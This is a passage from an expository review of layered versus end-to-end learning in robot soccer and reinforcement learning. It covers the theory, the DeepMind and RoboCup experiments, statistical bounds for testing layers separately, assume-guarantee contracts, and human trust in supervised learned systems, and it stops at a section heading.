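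Several theorems build on this contrast. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua constructed cases in which a system trained only on the final answer needs exponentially more examples than one trained in meaningful parts. They were thinking of self-driving cars, and both worked at Mobileye, a company that builds driving systems from such parts. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Shashua proved a more general result. They showed that a network can learn tasks that gradient training cannot learn from the final answer alone, provided the tasks break up into a manageable number of simple steps and the network also receives the intermediate results in training. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended the analysis to transformers, the type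 of network behind language models, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024).

These results require someone to know the right steps and supply correct answers to them during training, and each step may depend on only a few earlier results. Parity is also an extreme case because a partly correct guess at the hidden set gets no credit, whereas a slightly better soccer player usually scores slightly more. If the examples contain no errors, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations finds the hidden set from little more than 30 examples. The difficulty is therefore specific to learning by gradients and similar methods, which supports the more careful of Stone and Veloso's two claims about monolithic learning.

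The theorems also do not require a stack of separate learners. Wies and colleagues trained one network on all the intermediate answers. The theory supports choosing intermediate targets, and a designer can use them without freezing anything or keeping the parts separate afterwards.

### Skills as temporary teachers

Deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn by trial and error, gave learning the whole task at once a far better chance of working than it had in 1998. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used it to train simulated humanoids to play two-against-two football. Each player had 56 joints to control and a new decision to make every 30 milliseconds, and the researchers still trained them in three stages.

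1. **Movement.** The researchers recorded an hour and three-quarters of people playing football and cut it into clips of four to eight seconds. A separate policy learned to imitate each clip. They then trained a single network, the *motor module*, to reproduce what all these policies did. It takes the state of the body and a list of 60 numbers, the "motor intention", and returns joint movements. From here on it stays frozen, and later stages choose intentions instead of joint positions.
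2. **Drills.** Players learned to follow a moving target, to dribble, to shoot, and to kick to a target. The best policy from each drill then served as the model for a simpler one that does not know where the target is. The simplified dribbler, for instance, just tends to dribble.
3. **The game.** Populations of 16 players learned by playing full matches against one another. A penalty discouraged each player from behaving very differently from all four drill policies.

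Training one network to imitate others in this way is called *distillation*. The drill policies only influence how the player learns and are not part of the finished player. The motor module does remain, and it fits Stone and Veloso's definition fairly well because it is a learned, frozen function that determines which outputs the next stage can choose from.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the scheme, training three populations for each variant. Without the drill policies, all three populations learned degenerate ways of moving, even though they still had the motor module and extra rewards for useful behaviour, such as moving towards the ball. In two, the players rolled across the pitch instead of running. In the third, they could run but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands.

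When the researchers removed those extra rewards but kept the drills, the players also played poorly. They learned to score, but they moved slowly and could not get up after a fall. Adding two rewards for teamwork made the players worse than under the standard scheme, and they moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly.

This is good evidence that the middle stage mattered, because all three runs with it succeeded and all three without it failed. The comparison doesn't test learning the whole task at once, since every variant used the frozen motor module. The players with drills had also received extra training before the matches began.

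DeepMind's next project used real robots. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 51-centimetre humanoid with 20 joints to play one-on-one soccer. The robot learned in simulation and then played on a real pitch, where cameras around the edge tracked the robots and the ball. The researchers wanted to define as few skills as possible in advance and let the robot discover the rest, and they found that two were enough. One policy learned to get up, guided by key poses from the manufacturer's get-up routine. Another learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost at once and stayed down.

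When they left out this first stage, training failed in one of two ways, depending on the set-up. The robot either rolled along the ground or concentrated on staying upright and never learned to score.

In the second stage a new policy learned the full game, with one of the two skills as its teacher at any moment. The get-up skill taught it while it was on the ground and the soccer skill while it was upright. In simplified form, the new policy tried to maximise

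(1 − λ) Q − λ D

Here *Q* is the policy's expected future reward, and *D* measures how much its choice of actions differs from the teacher's. The weight λ varies between 0 and 1 during training. While the expected reward is below a set threshold, λ rises towards 1 and the policy mostly copies its teacher. Once the reward passes the threshold, λ falls to 0 and the policy learns from the game alone.

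The teacher's influence therefore ends once the pupil no longer needs it. In the keepaway researchers' terms, the earlier skill is guidance, not a constraint, so the robot can change how it gets up or kicks if the game rewards something else. It also learned the transitions between the two skills in the same training.

Its opponents in the second stage were earlier copies of itself. The researchers drew them only from the first quarter of the saved copies, because this kept the opponents from improving too quickly and made learning more stable.

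The finished robot walked 181% faster than the manufacturer's hand-written controller, turned 302% faster, and took 63% less time to get up. From a standing start its kick was slightly weaker, at 2.02 metres per second compared with 2.07, but with a run-up it reached 2.77. In a test where it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it scored in 29 of 50 attempts on the real pitch and 35 of 50 in simulation. These figures show that learning beat those particular scripts, which replay fixed movements without reacting to what the robot senses. The evidence that training in stages beat training all at once comes instead from the runs without the skills, which failed.

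Haarnoja and colleagues contrast their work with layered learning, which they describe as combining skills through a hierarchy fixed in advance. Their robot began with fewer skills and ended with one network. The two DeepMind projects support the same conclusion, but they are not fully independent evidence because they shared several researchers and much of their method.

With distillation, whether to learn skills in stages becomes a separate question from whether to keep them separate in the finished player. Both projects found that learning in stages worked where learning the whole game from the start failed, but neither found a need to keep the skills as separate parts. However, a designer who merges them can't take out the get-up or kicking part and test it alone, as Stone and Veloso could when they tested their interceptor on a thousand shots.

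### Learned behaviours in a hand-built robot

WisTex United, a joint team from two universities, did the opposite and kept everything separate. It played in RoboCup's Standard Platform League, where every team uses the same NAO robots and each robot has to see and decide for itself, without cameras around the pitch. In 2024 the team won the Challenge Shield, the league's second division, winning seven of its eight games and outscoring its opponents 39 to 7. Stone was one of its senior members.

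In *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the robot's vision, localisation, walking and kicking from software published by B-Human, the previous year's champions in the top division. They replaced only the part that decides what to do, with four learned policies and a short list of hand-written rules for choosing among them.

- *Positioning* takes over when an upright teammate is closer to the ball.
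- *Near-goal* takes over when the robot is near the ball in the opponents' goal box.
- *Ball duel* takes over when an opponent is within half a metre of the ball.
- *Mid-field* handles everything else.

Dividing the task let the team train each policy in a suitable simulator. Training a single robot over the whole pitch in an accurate simulator would have taken weeks. The team therefore trained three of the policies in a crude simulator that represents robots as moving rectangles, and used the accurate one only for near-goal, which needs precision in a small area.

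To check this choice, Labiosa and colleagues also trained a near-goal policy in the crude simulator. On real robots facing a goalkeeper and a defender, it scored in four of ten attempts, compared with nine of ten for the policy trained in the accurate simulator. In the accurate simulator, the two policies did about equally well, at 62 and 60 goals in 100, so simulated tests alone would not have shown which was better on real robots.

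Separate parts were also easy to change during the tournament. When near-goal did well in early games, the team enlarged the area where it took over. The team beat the same opponent 2–1 in its first game and 8–0 in its last, and credits such adjustments for much of the improvement.

The researchers tested the division of the task into separate policies by removing one at a time and letting a real robot attack a weakened defender and goalkeeper. The robot scored in six of ten attempts with the complete set, never without the mid-field policy, three times without the ball-duel policy, and four times without the near-goal policy. With so few attempts, only the drop to zero is too large to put down to chance. The test also provides little evidence about learning the whole task at once, because removing a policy from a divided system leaves a gap that a single policy would have learned to fill.

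Labiosa and colleagues did not try training one network for the whole game, which they say would require "prohibitively high compute resources". The closest attempt they mention is a DeepMind robot that learned to play from its own camera images, but in short one-on-one matches. League games last 20 minutes, have at least five players on each team, and follow fuller rules.

WisTex United's success therefore shows that learned decisions can work well inside a hand-built system. It is weaker evidence for layered learning, because none of the four policies contributed to training another, so the system does not meet Stone's own 2000 definition of layered learning.

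### What humanoid builders do now

Teams that build humanoid robots have more data and computing power than any RoboCup team, but many still divide the work between networks. A large vision-language model, which takes in images and written instructions, is too slow to keep a robot balanced, so a smaller, faster network usually turns its output into movement.

Layers divided in this way are not always trained separately. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a vision-language part that interprets the scene and a second part that generates movements, and Nvidia trained the two together. The robot company Figure did the same with its Helix system in 2025. The slower network in Helix updates its plan several times a second and the faster one issues commands 200 times a second, but during training, errors in the final movement adjust the weights of both. Such systems run in layers, but their main training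 resembles monolithic learning. In 2026 Figure added a third network at the bottom for balance and whole-body movement, which had learned from recordings of people. This network is closer to the DeepMind footballers' motor module.

Layers can run at different speeds, which is a practical reason to use them that has little to do with whether they make learning easier. A designer might need two networks because no single network is both large enough to understand an instruction and fast enough to prevent a fall.

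Direct comparisons on humanoids are scarce. The experiments with REFINE-DP and H^2MARL compared only ways of training two levels, so they do not show how a single undivided network would have performed. FC Portugal's recent RoboCup titles do not show which approach is better either, because the team changed so much else in the same years.

### Is the benefit only better exploration?

A reinforcement learner can improve only on behaviour it has tried. A robot that moves its joints at random will twitch on the spot, while one that already knows how to walk and picks random destinations will cover the whole room and may find a reward. Better exploration may be all that a hierarchy contributes, in which case a single network with a better way of exploring should do just as well.

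*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. In the best hierarchical system, an upper policy set a target position every ten time steps and a lower policy moved the joints to reach it. Systems of this kind learned the tasks well, while ordinary single policies made almost no progress.

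The researchers separated a hierarchy's effect on the experience a robot collects from its effect on how the robot learns from that experience. A hierarchical robot explored as usual while a second, non-hierarchical policy learned from recordings of what it did. In three of the four tasks, this "shadow" policy performed about as well as the hierarchy, provided it learned from the summed rewards of several consecutive steps rather than from one step at a time. In the simplest maze, the hierarchy kept an advantage.

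They also varied how long the upper policy kept to one target. Keeping the same target for longer during exploration helped in three tasks. For learning, having the upper policy consider more than one step at a time mattered in two of the tasks, but the exact number of steps above one made no clear difference. They also designed two simpler exploration methods that borrowed ideas from hierarchies, and with these a single policy could compete with the hierarchical ones.

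The result of this careful experiment fits what happened at DeepMind, where Liu and colleagues introduced drill policies partly to help exploration, and the players no longer needed them once they had learned the game. The objection is therefore strong against the view that a finished system must have layers to perform well, but much weaker against training in stages, because good exploration is a real benefit that designers still have to provide. Nachum and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jong and others that also traced much of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration, but only when the designers had built in a great deal of knowledge about the task. A passing drill is one way to build in such knowledge.

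Exploration also cannot explain every case. The hospital classifiers learned from existing records, and the parity learner receives its examples at random, so neither explores. If intermediate questions help in these cases, they must make the answer easier to find in the same data.

Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks they studied. All four tasks used the same kind of robot, and the researchers had chosen floor positions as the targets the upper policy could set, which suits mazes and block-pushing. Their upper and lower policies also learned together, with no separate exercises. In contrast, Stone and Veloso trained their pass evaluator on labelled practice passes, which gave it information that no amount of exploration would extract from the final score of a match.

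*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how a learner decides which of its earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. In its experiments, hierarchical agents generally did better than flat ones, although their results often varied more in the first few episodes. The advantage shrank as the researchers added further levels. They suspected that their simple exploration method, taking occasional random actions, becomes less reliable when each action lasts longer. Adding a level may therefore make exploration harder unless the upper levels also have a sensible way of choosing what to try.

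## What does testing each layer prove about the whole system?

A designer who keeps the layers separate can test each one alone, as Stone and Veloso did with their interceptor and pass evaluator. These tests support a claim about the whole system only under three conditions.

1. Each layer has a stated requirement, and an observer can tell whether the layer met it in a given run.
2. The whole task succeeds whenever every layer meets its requirement.
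3. The designer tests each layer in the conditions that the other layers will create.

In tests of its layers, the soccer player stopped 91% of shots and completed 65% of passes. These rates do not combine into a chance of winning, because a team could intercept every ball, complete every pass and still lose.

Suppose a robot has to get up, walk to a ball and kick it over a line. The getup layer must leave the robot standing, the walking layer must bring it to the ball in a stance from which it can kick, and the kicking layer must send the ball over the line. If all three layers do this, the robot completes the task.

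### Adding up the failures

A run of this robot can fail only if at least one layer breaks its requirement. Let pᵢ be the probability that layer *i* does so during one run. Then, for *n* layers,

probability that the system fails ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This is Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. The chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The bound holds even if the layers' failures are not independent. If the kick tends to fail in the same runs as the walk, the sum counts those runs twice and overstates the failure rate, but the sum never understates the rate. The sum also ignores any backup that could rescue a run after a layer has failed.

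The bound holds even though the walk was tested only with a robot that had got up properly. After a bad getup, the walk starts in untested conditions and may fail far more often than its tests suggest. But the bound attributes each failed run only to the first layer that broke its requirement. Every other layer had met its requirement until then, so that first layer failed under the conditions in which it was tested.

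The failure rates must be for a whole run. If a job needs ten good kicks, a kick that fails once in a thousand attempts can add as much as 1 percentage point to the total failure rate.

### How much a clean record is worth

Testing does not reveal pᵢ itself. A layer with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean record is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

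(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A layer that fails more than about 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. For other numbers of trials, the corresponding failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

The approximation is poor for small samples, which need the exact formula. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) gives the example of ten trials without a failure, where the formula puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 26%. WisTex United gave each version of its near-goal policy ten attempts on real robots, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a true failure rate of one in four. Once a trial fails, there is no such simple formula, and a computer has to search for the bound. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

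With three layers, all three bounds have to be right. If each has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. To keep that chance to 5%, the designer can allow each bound a 1.67% chance of being too low. The bound for 300 clean trials then rises to about 1.36% per layer, and the three add up to 4.1%. To bring the total down to 1%, each layer needs about 1,227 clean trials.

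This method is overly cautious because it adds up the worst plausible failure rate for every layer, and three layers that were all that bad would be very unlikely to pass all their tests. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) gives an example with two parts that must both work, one with six clean tests and the other with eight. Combining a separate limit for each part shows only that the system works at least 41.7% of the time, at 90% confidence. Analysing the two sets of tests together raises that lower limit to 68.1%.

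The same reasoning applies to the robot's three layers. If their failure rates add up to *s*, the chance of seeing no failures in all 900 trials is at most (1 − s/3)⁹⁰⁰. This bound falls to 5% when *s* is about 1%.

| What the designer tests | Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 300 | 1.0% |
| Three layers, separate bounds added | 300 each, 900 in all | 4.1% |
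| Three layers, separate bounds added | 1,227 each, 3,681 in all | 1.0% |
| Three layers, results analysed together | 300 each, 900 in all | 1.0% |
| Whole system | 900 | 0.3% |

Dividing the tests among layers does not by itself tighten the bound. Even with the better analysis, 900 trials of single layers prove no more than 300 trials of the whole robot.

Layer tests can still be the better choice. They save time if a trial of one layer takes less than a third as long as a full run, which is easy when a shot at goal takes seconds and a match takes ten minutes. They also locate faults, since a failed kick trial points to the kick, whereas a lost match could have many causes. And a designer can reuse the results if the same layer goes into another robot.

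Layer tests tighten the bound when the designer knows something more about the system. Suppose separate evidence shows that the robot falls in at most one run in 100. If the getup fails at most 1% of the time, failed getups can spoil at most one run in 10,000. Showing this with full runs would take a very long time, because few would include a fall. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence about how often the robot falls.

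### Testing in the wrong situations

All these figures assume that the trials resemble actual use. Let t(s) be the share of test trials in which the layer faces situation *s*, u(s) the share in use, and f(s) how often the layer fails there. The failure rate in testing is the sum of t(s) f(s) over all situations, and in use it is the sum of u(s) f(s). If use brings up no situation more than *k* times as often as testing did, then u(s) ≤ k t(s), and

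failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in testing

Suppose a kick fails half the time when the robot arrives unsteady and never otherwise. If the robot is unsteady at the start of 2% of test trials, the measured failure rate is 1%. If it arrives unsteady 20% of the time in matches, the kick fails 10% of the time there. Here *k* is 10, and an upper bound of 1% from 300 trials without a failure would also become 10%.

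If the tests never included a situation, no value of *k* is large enough, so the tests give no bound for that situation. This happened with UT Austin Villa's kicks, which the robots had practised only from a fixed spot but then had to use after walking.

The pass evaluator shows how easily a designer can miss such a gap. Its features described where the players were but not how well they could intercept the ball, so it would give better and worse players the same score if they were in the same positions. The tests covered only one level of skill, that of the interception network, so they put no bound on the error once Stone and Veloso replaced that network in their own team. Repeating the trials with the new skill would have given a new estimate of the error.

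Pass selection used the tree in conditions even less like those of its tests. The practice passes had all gone to teammates, but the tree now scored kicks towards fixed points on the pitch, whether or not a teammate was there.

### When the upper layer picks the weak spot

The situations a lower layer has to handle depend partly on the layer above. If the upper layer learns by maximising a reward, its choices can lead more often to situations the lower layer handles badly. Suppose a planner can choose among 100 walking speeds, and the robot falls half the time at the highest speed and never at the others. Testing each speed equally often gives a failure rate of 0.5%, which is accurate for a planner that uses every speed equally often. But a planner rewarded only for speed will always choose the highest, and the robot will then fall in half its runs.

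The same thing happens when the lower layer supplies estimates, as it did when passers chose the highest of three pass scores. The more options the upper layer has, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high.

Layered learning offers some protection, because the upper layer usually trains with the actual lower layer. If the robot falls during training and loses enough reward for it, the planner learns to avoid the highest speed. But this works only for failures that training reproduces. A simulated robot may stay upright at a speed that would topple a real one, so the planner would not learn to slow down. Gu and colleagues trained a humanoid planner above a frozen controller, and the planner could still learn to send that controller excessive commands.

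A designer can record what the finished upper layer requests and test the lower layer again on those requests. This loses some of the convenience of independent tests, because the retest has to wait for the upper layer. The requests may also change again if the upper layer is trained further. The designer can instead limit the interface to requests within the tested range, but the upper layer can still make the requests that the lower layer handles worst far more often than the tests did.

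### Test records after retraining

If the designer resumes training a layer after testing it, the test results apply to a policy that no longer exists. MacAlpine and Stone count an old layer relearned under new conditions as a new learned layer, and it should be tested as one too.

The number of parameters changed is a poor guide to how much testing the designer must repeat. UT Austin Villa relearned only two of the fast kick's 35 parameters, but those two set where the robot stands, so they affect every kick. The simulated drones lost a perfect refuelling skill after further training on surveying.

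In concurrent layered learning, the lower layer can keep changing while the layer above it trains, so its test results aren't lasting until all training ends. By then its original requirement may also be out of date. The coevolved keepaway interceptor reached the ball more slowly than one trained in its own exercise, but it helped the team score more, so a test of speed alone would have rated it as worse. The designer therefore has to review the requirement before repeating the test.

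Testing several versions of a layer and reporting only one that passes can make the layer look more reliable than it is. A layer that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. If a designer retrains it ten times without improving it and tests each version, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) gives a similar warning about developers who set a classifier's operating point to pass such a test. Designers can reduce the risk by choosing one version before the final test, or by counting every attempt in the analysis.

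Besides making training easier, freezing a layer thus keeps existing test results valid. The amount of work that reopening a layer creates also depends on what the other layers relied on. If the walk changes, the kick's tests may no longer apply, because they started where the old walk ended. A designer can keep those tests only by showing that the new walk still delivers what the kick needs, so those needs must be written down.

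### Writing down what each part relies on

An *assume-guarantee contract* is such a statement, with an assumption *A* that the component may rely on and a guarantee *G* that it must deliver. The component satisfies the contract in a given run if *G* holds or *A* was false. If a kick assumes that the robot is standing, and fails because the robot arrived lying on its back, the kick has still satisfied its contract, although the walk has probably violated its own.

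*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts of this kind into a figure for a whole system. One of its examples is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the car in front.

1. Divide the system into components. The car has a perception system that estimates the distance ahead, a control system that sets the throttle, and an actuator that accelerates or brakes.
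2. Write a contract for each. Perception must give the distance to within a certain error. If that distance is below a danger threshold, control must order full braking. When it does, the actuator must slow the car by a given amount.
3. Prove that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole car.
4. Find evidence for each contract by testing it in simulation, proving it mathematically, or assuming it on outside grounds such as a manufacturer's specification.
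5. Combine the evidence. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The last step is the sum bound, written in terms of success. Vin and colleagues also multiply the confidence levels of the separate pieces of evidence. This is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, but it doesn't require the components' failures to be independent.

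The car has three distance sensors (a radar, a laser and a camera), and the perception system uses the median of their readings. The manufacturers are supposed to guarantee that the radar is accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate, however wrong the camera is. This proof covered 35% of the situations, so the whole testing budget could go to the other 65%.

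After eight hours of simulation using the contracts, the tool could show with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance at least 94.59% of the time. Eight hours of testing the car as a single unit gave a lower bound of only 91.55% at the same confidence level. With the contracts, 15 minutes of testing was enough to exceed that bound.

In the other example, a drone flew along a wall in varying wind. A proof covered 53% of the situations, and the guaranteed success rate rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The bound on failures fell by about half, roughly what doubling the number of tests would have achieved, because skipping 53% of the cases lets the same amount of testing cover about twice as many. The gain came from what the researchers knew or assumed about the sensors, and dividing the system into components gave them a way to use that knowledge.

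Much of the conclusion depends on those assumptions. Vin and colleagues tested no real sensors and assumed that the manufacturers' guarantees held. They also assumed that the car's brakes would work as specified at least 99% of the time, because separate tests could establish this. They ran all their own tests in simulation and left the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. Writing those for the car by hand took significant time, whereas Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A separate program, Lean, checked the drone proofs, so the result does not depend on trusting the assistant. But Lean can check only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so engineers still have to measure whether a real radar meets its specification.

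Contracts are harder to use when components depend on one another in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers learning agents whose *shields* restrict the actions each may take. Each agent's contract assumes that all the others keep theirs, so none can be established independently. This is harmless for a promise such as "never enter an occupied square", because before any collision, some agent must be the first to break its promise, while the others are still keeping theirs. The argument fails for a promise such as "move once the other robot has moved", because two robots could wait for each other for ever without either breaking its promise.

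### Contracts for learned policies

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, applied similar reasoning to policies learned by reinforcement. Their subsystems run one after another, and no subsystem takes part in training another, so this is not layered learning in Stone and Veloso's sense. But it faces the same testing problem. Each subsystem has

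- *entry conditions*, the states from which it may start;
- *exit conditions*, the states in which it must finish;
- a time limit; and
- a required success probability *p*.

Each subsystem's policy must reach an exit condition in time, with probability at least *p*, from every one of its entry conditions. If any of a subsystem's exit conditions are also entry conditions for another subsystem, all of them must be. A subsystem that finishes successfully therefore leaves the next one in a valid starting state.

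The researchers represent the whole system as a map. At each point, a chosen subsystem either leads to the next point, with probability *p*, or ends the run in failure. They prove that if every subsystem meets its requirement, the real system succeeds at least as often as the map predicts. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work, contains the same theorem for agents that can observe the full state of their environment.

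For five subsystems in a row, each with a required success rate of 99%, the map gives 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, and the sum bound gives 95%. Multiplying is valid here even if the subsystems affect one another, because each must reach its required rate from every entry condition, including the worst one its predecessor could leave.

Because the requirement holds for every entry condition, it also covers distribution shift inside the entry set. It holds even for the hardest starting state, so how often that state comes up in use no longer matters.

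### Training to a required success rate

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth. The agent had to travel from one corner to another without touching the lava in some of the rooms, and to succeed at least 95% of the time. It had twelve subsystems, each for crossing a room. To make the task uncertain, the simulator replaced one action in ten with a different one.

1. Calculate the lowest requirements that would give 95% overall along some route.
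2. Choose a subsystem that is below its requirement and train it for 50,000 steps.
3. Run its policy 300 times from random entry conditions and record how often it succeeds.
4. Recalculate the route and the requirements from the measured rates, and repeat. Once a subsystem has trained for 500,000 steps, treat its measured rate as the best it can do.

The program first chose the shortest route, which used four subsystems and passed through the lava. The subsystem for the upper lava room needed a success rate of 97% but reached only 88%. After 800,000 training steps across all the subsystems, the program switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. Each of its five subsystems had to succeed 99% of the time, and once they did, the whole system succeeded more than 95% of the time. Testing the subsystems separately had shown which one was weak, so the program could plan around it.

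Throughout training, the predicted success rate for the complete system was close to the measured rate. In another version, the agent saw only small images of its immediate surroundings. Its lava-room subsystem reached a 94% success rate, but the prediction for the whole route was 91%, so the program changed the route again.

The researchers also trained a single policy for the whole labyrinth. It needed about 30 million training steps, compared with fewer than two million for the divided system. In a version with a rolling ball and realistic physics, the single policy still fell short after more than 13 million steps, while the divided system needed 450,000. Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair because only the divided system had the entry and exit conditions. The divided system's published step counts also leave out the 300 test runs after each round of training.

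The clearest benefit was that subsystems could be reused. The researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained the ball-rolling system on each in turn. The first labyrinth needed three new subsystems and 150,000 training steps, while the second needed only one new subsystem. In the fourth, the program assembled a route entirely from old subsystems and predicted that the route would meet the 95% requirement, without taking any steps there.

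To make this possible, the researchers gave each policy the ball's position relative to the start of the current subtask rather than the start of the labyrinth. Otherwise, the same room in a new place would have produced unfamiliar inputs, and the old test results would not have applied.

### What the tests leave unverified

The theorem requires a minimum success rate from every entry condition, but the 300 test runs start from random entry conditions and measure an average. Suppose a subsystem has 100 entry conditions, always fails from one and always succeeds from the rest. Its average success rate is 99%, which looks sufficient, but if the previous subsystem always finishes in the one condition that causes failure, the whole system always fails.

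A designer would need 299 trials without a failure from each of the 100 states, or nearly 30,000 in all, to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate from each state is at most 1%. The rolling ball has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so the designer could never test them all. They would need some further argument, such as a proof that the success rate changes little between neighbouring states.

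Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. A subsystem that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs meets a 99% requirement by this method, but its average failure rate could still be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are only rough estimates of the minimum, but show that they were good enough for deciding what to train. A prediction of 95% for an untried labyrinth is therefore calculated from estimates, although the theorem behind it is exact.

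The entry conditions must also include everything that affects the next skill. In the kitchen experiments by Wagh and colleagues, a skill could fail because an earlier one had left a drawer open. That state would have counted as a valid start under a contract that covered only the robot's arm and the object to be picked up.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extended the approach to teams whose members have different abilities. In its main example, a king, a rook and a knight move around a maze roughly as they do in chess. They must press plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne, and some gates open only while two pieces stand on different plates.

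A person supplies a plan of the events that must happen, including any alternative routes. The program turns each event into a contract with a time limit and a required success probability. Each contract also includes a record of whether the event may be needed later, is needed now, or can no longer be needed. The researchers prove that these records together reproduce the original plan exactly. This removes one source of error, because nobody has to check by hand that the subtasks add up to the team's task.

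Any piece that can satisfy a contract may take it on, and the program learns during training which piece suits each event. In one training run, the king pressed the first yellow plate only 1% of the time. The program switched to another route and later reassigned two of that route's events to the knight. By the end, the measured success rate for every event on the route was at least 98%. In three other cooperative tasks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final test episode.

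Klukas and Neary state that their measured rates are not certified lower bounds, and that certification would need bounds that hold for every entry condition. Their method carries out one event at a time and assumes that idle agents do not interfere with the acting one. Pieces in the maze can share a square, so a waiting piece never blocks another. In a soccer match, all the players move at once and opponents interfere on purpose, so the method's guarantees would not apply.

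## Does layering give people good reason to trust the system?

An engineer can use a clean test record to estimate how often a layer will fail. The person in charge of the finished system must decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to let it carry on when it does something unfamiliar. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, argued that layered learning could help with this decision too. Lange and Verbancsics, who worked at a US Navy research centre, were thinking of commanders in charge of unmanned vehicles.

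### The commander's problem

Lange and colleagues expected unmanned vehicles to carry out basic tasks without help and to cooperate as teams. One person could then oversee many vehicles, each of which had previously needed one or more operators. They called this *sparse supervisory control* and saw little difference between it and military command. The commander sets the aim, watches progress, and steps in when the team's decisions depart from that aim.

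Commanders share a language and training with human crews, which helps them tell a clever manoeuvre from a mistake. They lack this common ground with a neural network. Engineers can devise a code for orders and status reports that both people and machines can read, but the commander still won't know what the network does with an order. Practising together would help, but Lange and colleagues also wanted the vehicles to keep learning after deployment so that they wouldn't have to return to the laboratory whenever the enemy changed tactics. A commander would therefore meet behaviour that had never come up in practice, and could miss a malfunction or interrupt a manoeuvre that was strange but correct.

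Lange and colleagues doubted that a single learning method could handle a large team. They also thought people unlikely to trust a system in which a few components made so many decisions. Layered learning would divide those decisions among layers. For a naval system, they suggested layers to classify the targets found by reconnaissance, to plan and schedule patrols, and to control each vehicle reactively. Designers could choose where the system learns and where it keeps to fixed rules, and could add more learning later. They concluded that building complex behaviour this way would let people gain "confidence and trust" at each layer.

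The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Control of Agent-Based Systems*, an undated project description, also proposes layered learning and predicts a considerable impact on military command and control.

Being able to mix rules and learning is an advantage, since people can read a rule. But this ability comes from dividing the system into parts, which WisTex United did without layered learning. A fixed rule also protects only its own layer. If a learned planner sends a patrol to the wrong place, a hand-written steering rule will still take it there.

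### An experiment without layers or supervisors

The 2013 paper does report an experiment, but it addresses a different question. Simulated vehicles patrolled a square area and had to detect threats appearing at its edges. One team followed a scripted search pattern, while the other used policies learned by multiagent HyperNEAT, an evolutionary method that generates each vehicle's neural network from its position in the team. To add a vehicle, the program generates a network for the new position.

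In the training task, with seven vehicles and threats from all four sides, the learned and scripted policies did equally well. When threats came from only two sides, the learned policy did significantly better. In a third version, with eleven vehicles, the learned policy missed no threats, while the scripted policy could not use the extra vehicles and its results hardly changed.

Lange and colleagues took this as evidence that learned policies cope better with change. The evidence is limited, because a designer who knew there would be eleven vehicles could have written a different script. It also doesn't show anything about layered learning, since one learning method produced the whole team's policy. Nobody supervised the vehicles or reported how far they trusted them. Lange and colleagues found the learned behaviour hard to interpret even in this small task, which illustrates the commander's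 problem but doesn't test their solution.

### Teaching agents to behave recognisably

Their other proposal was to make learned behaviour look more human using FALCONET, a two-phase training method from Stein's 2009 doctoral thesis.

1. People perform selected tasks from many different starting points. The program trains a neural network on these recordings and scores it by how closely it copies their decisions.
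2. The network then practises the task, and the program scores it by how well it performs.

According to Lange and colleagues, agents trained this way performed at least as well as agents that had only practised. They also kept small quirks of the people they had copied, which observers could interpret.

The first phase is guidance in the keepaway researchers' sense, because practice can still change what the agent learned by imitation. As the agent improves on its human model, its behaviour may become less familiar. Familiar behaviour can also mislead the commander, because a vehicle that moves as if a person were steering it may still fail where no person would, and the commander may not be able to predict this from how it moves.

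### When trust and ability differ

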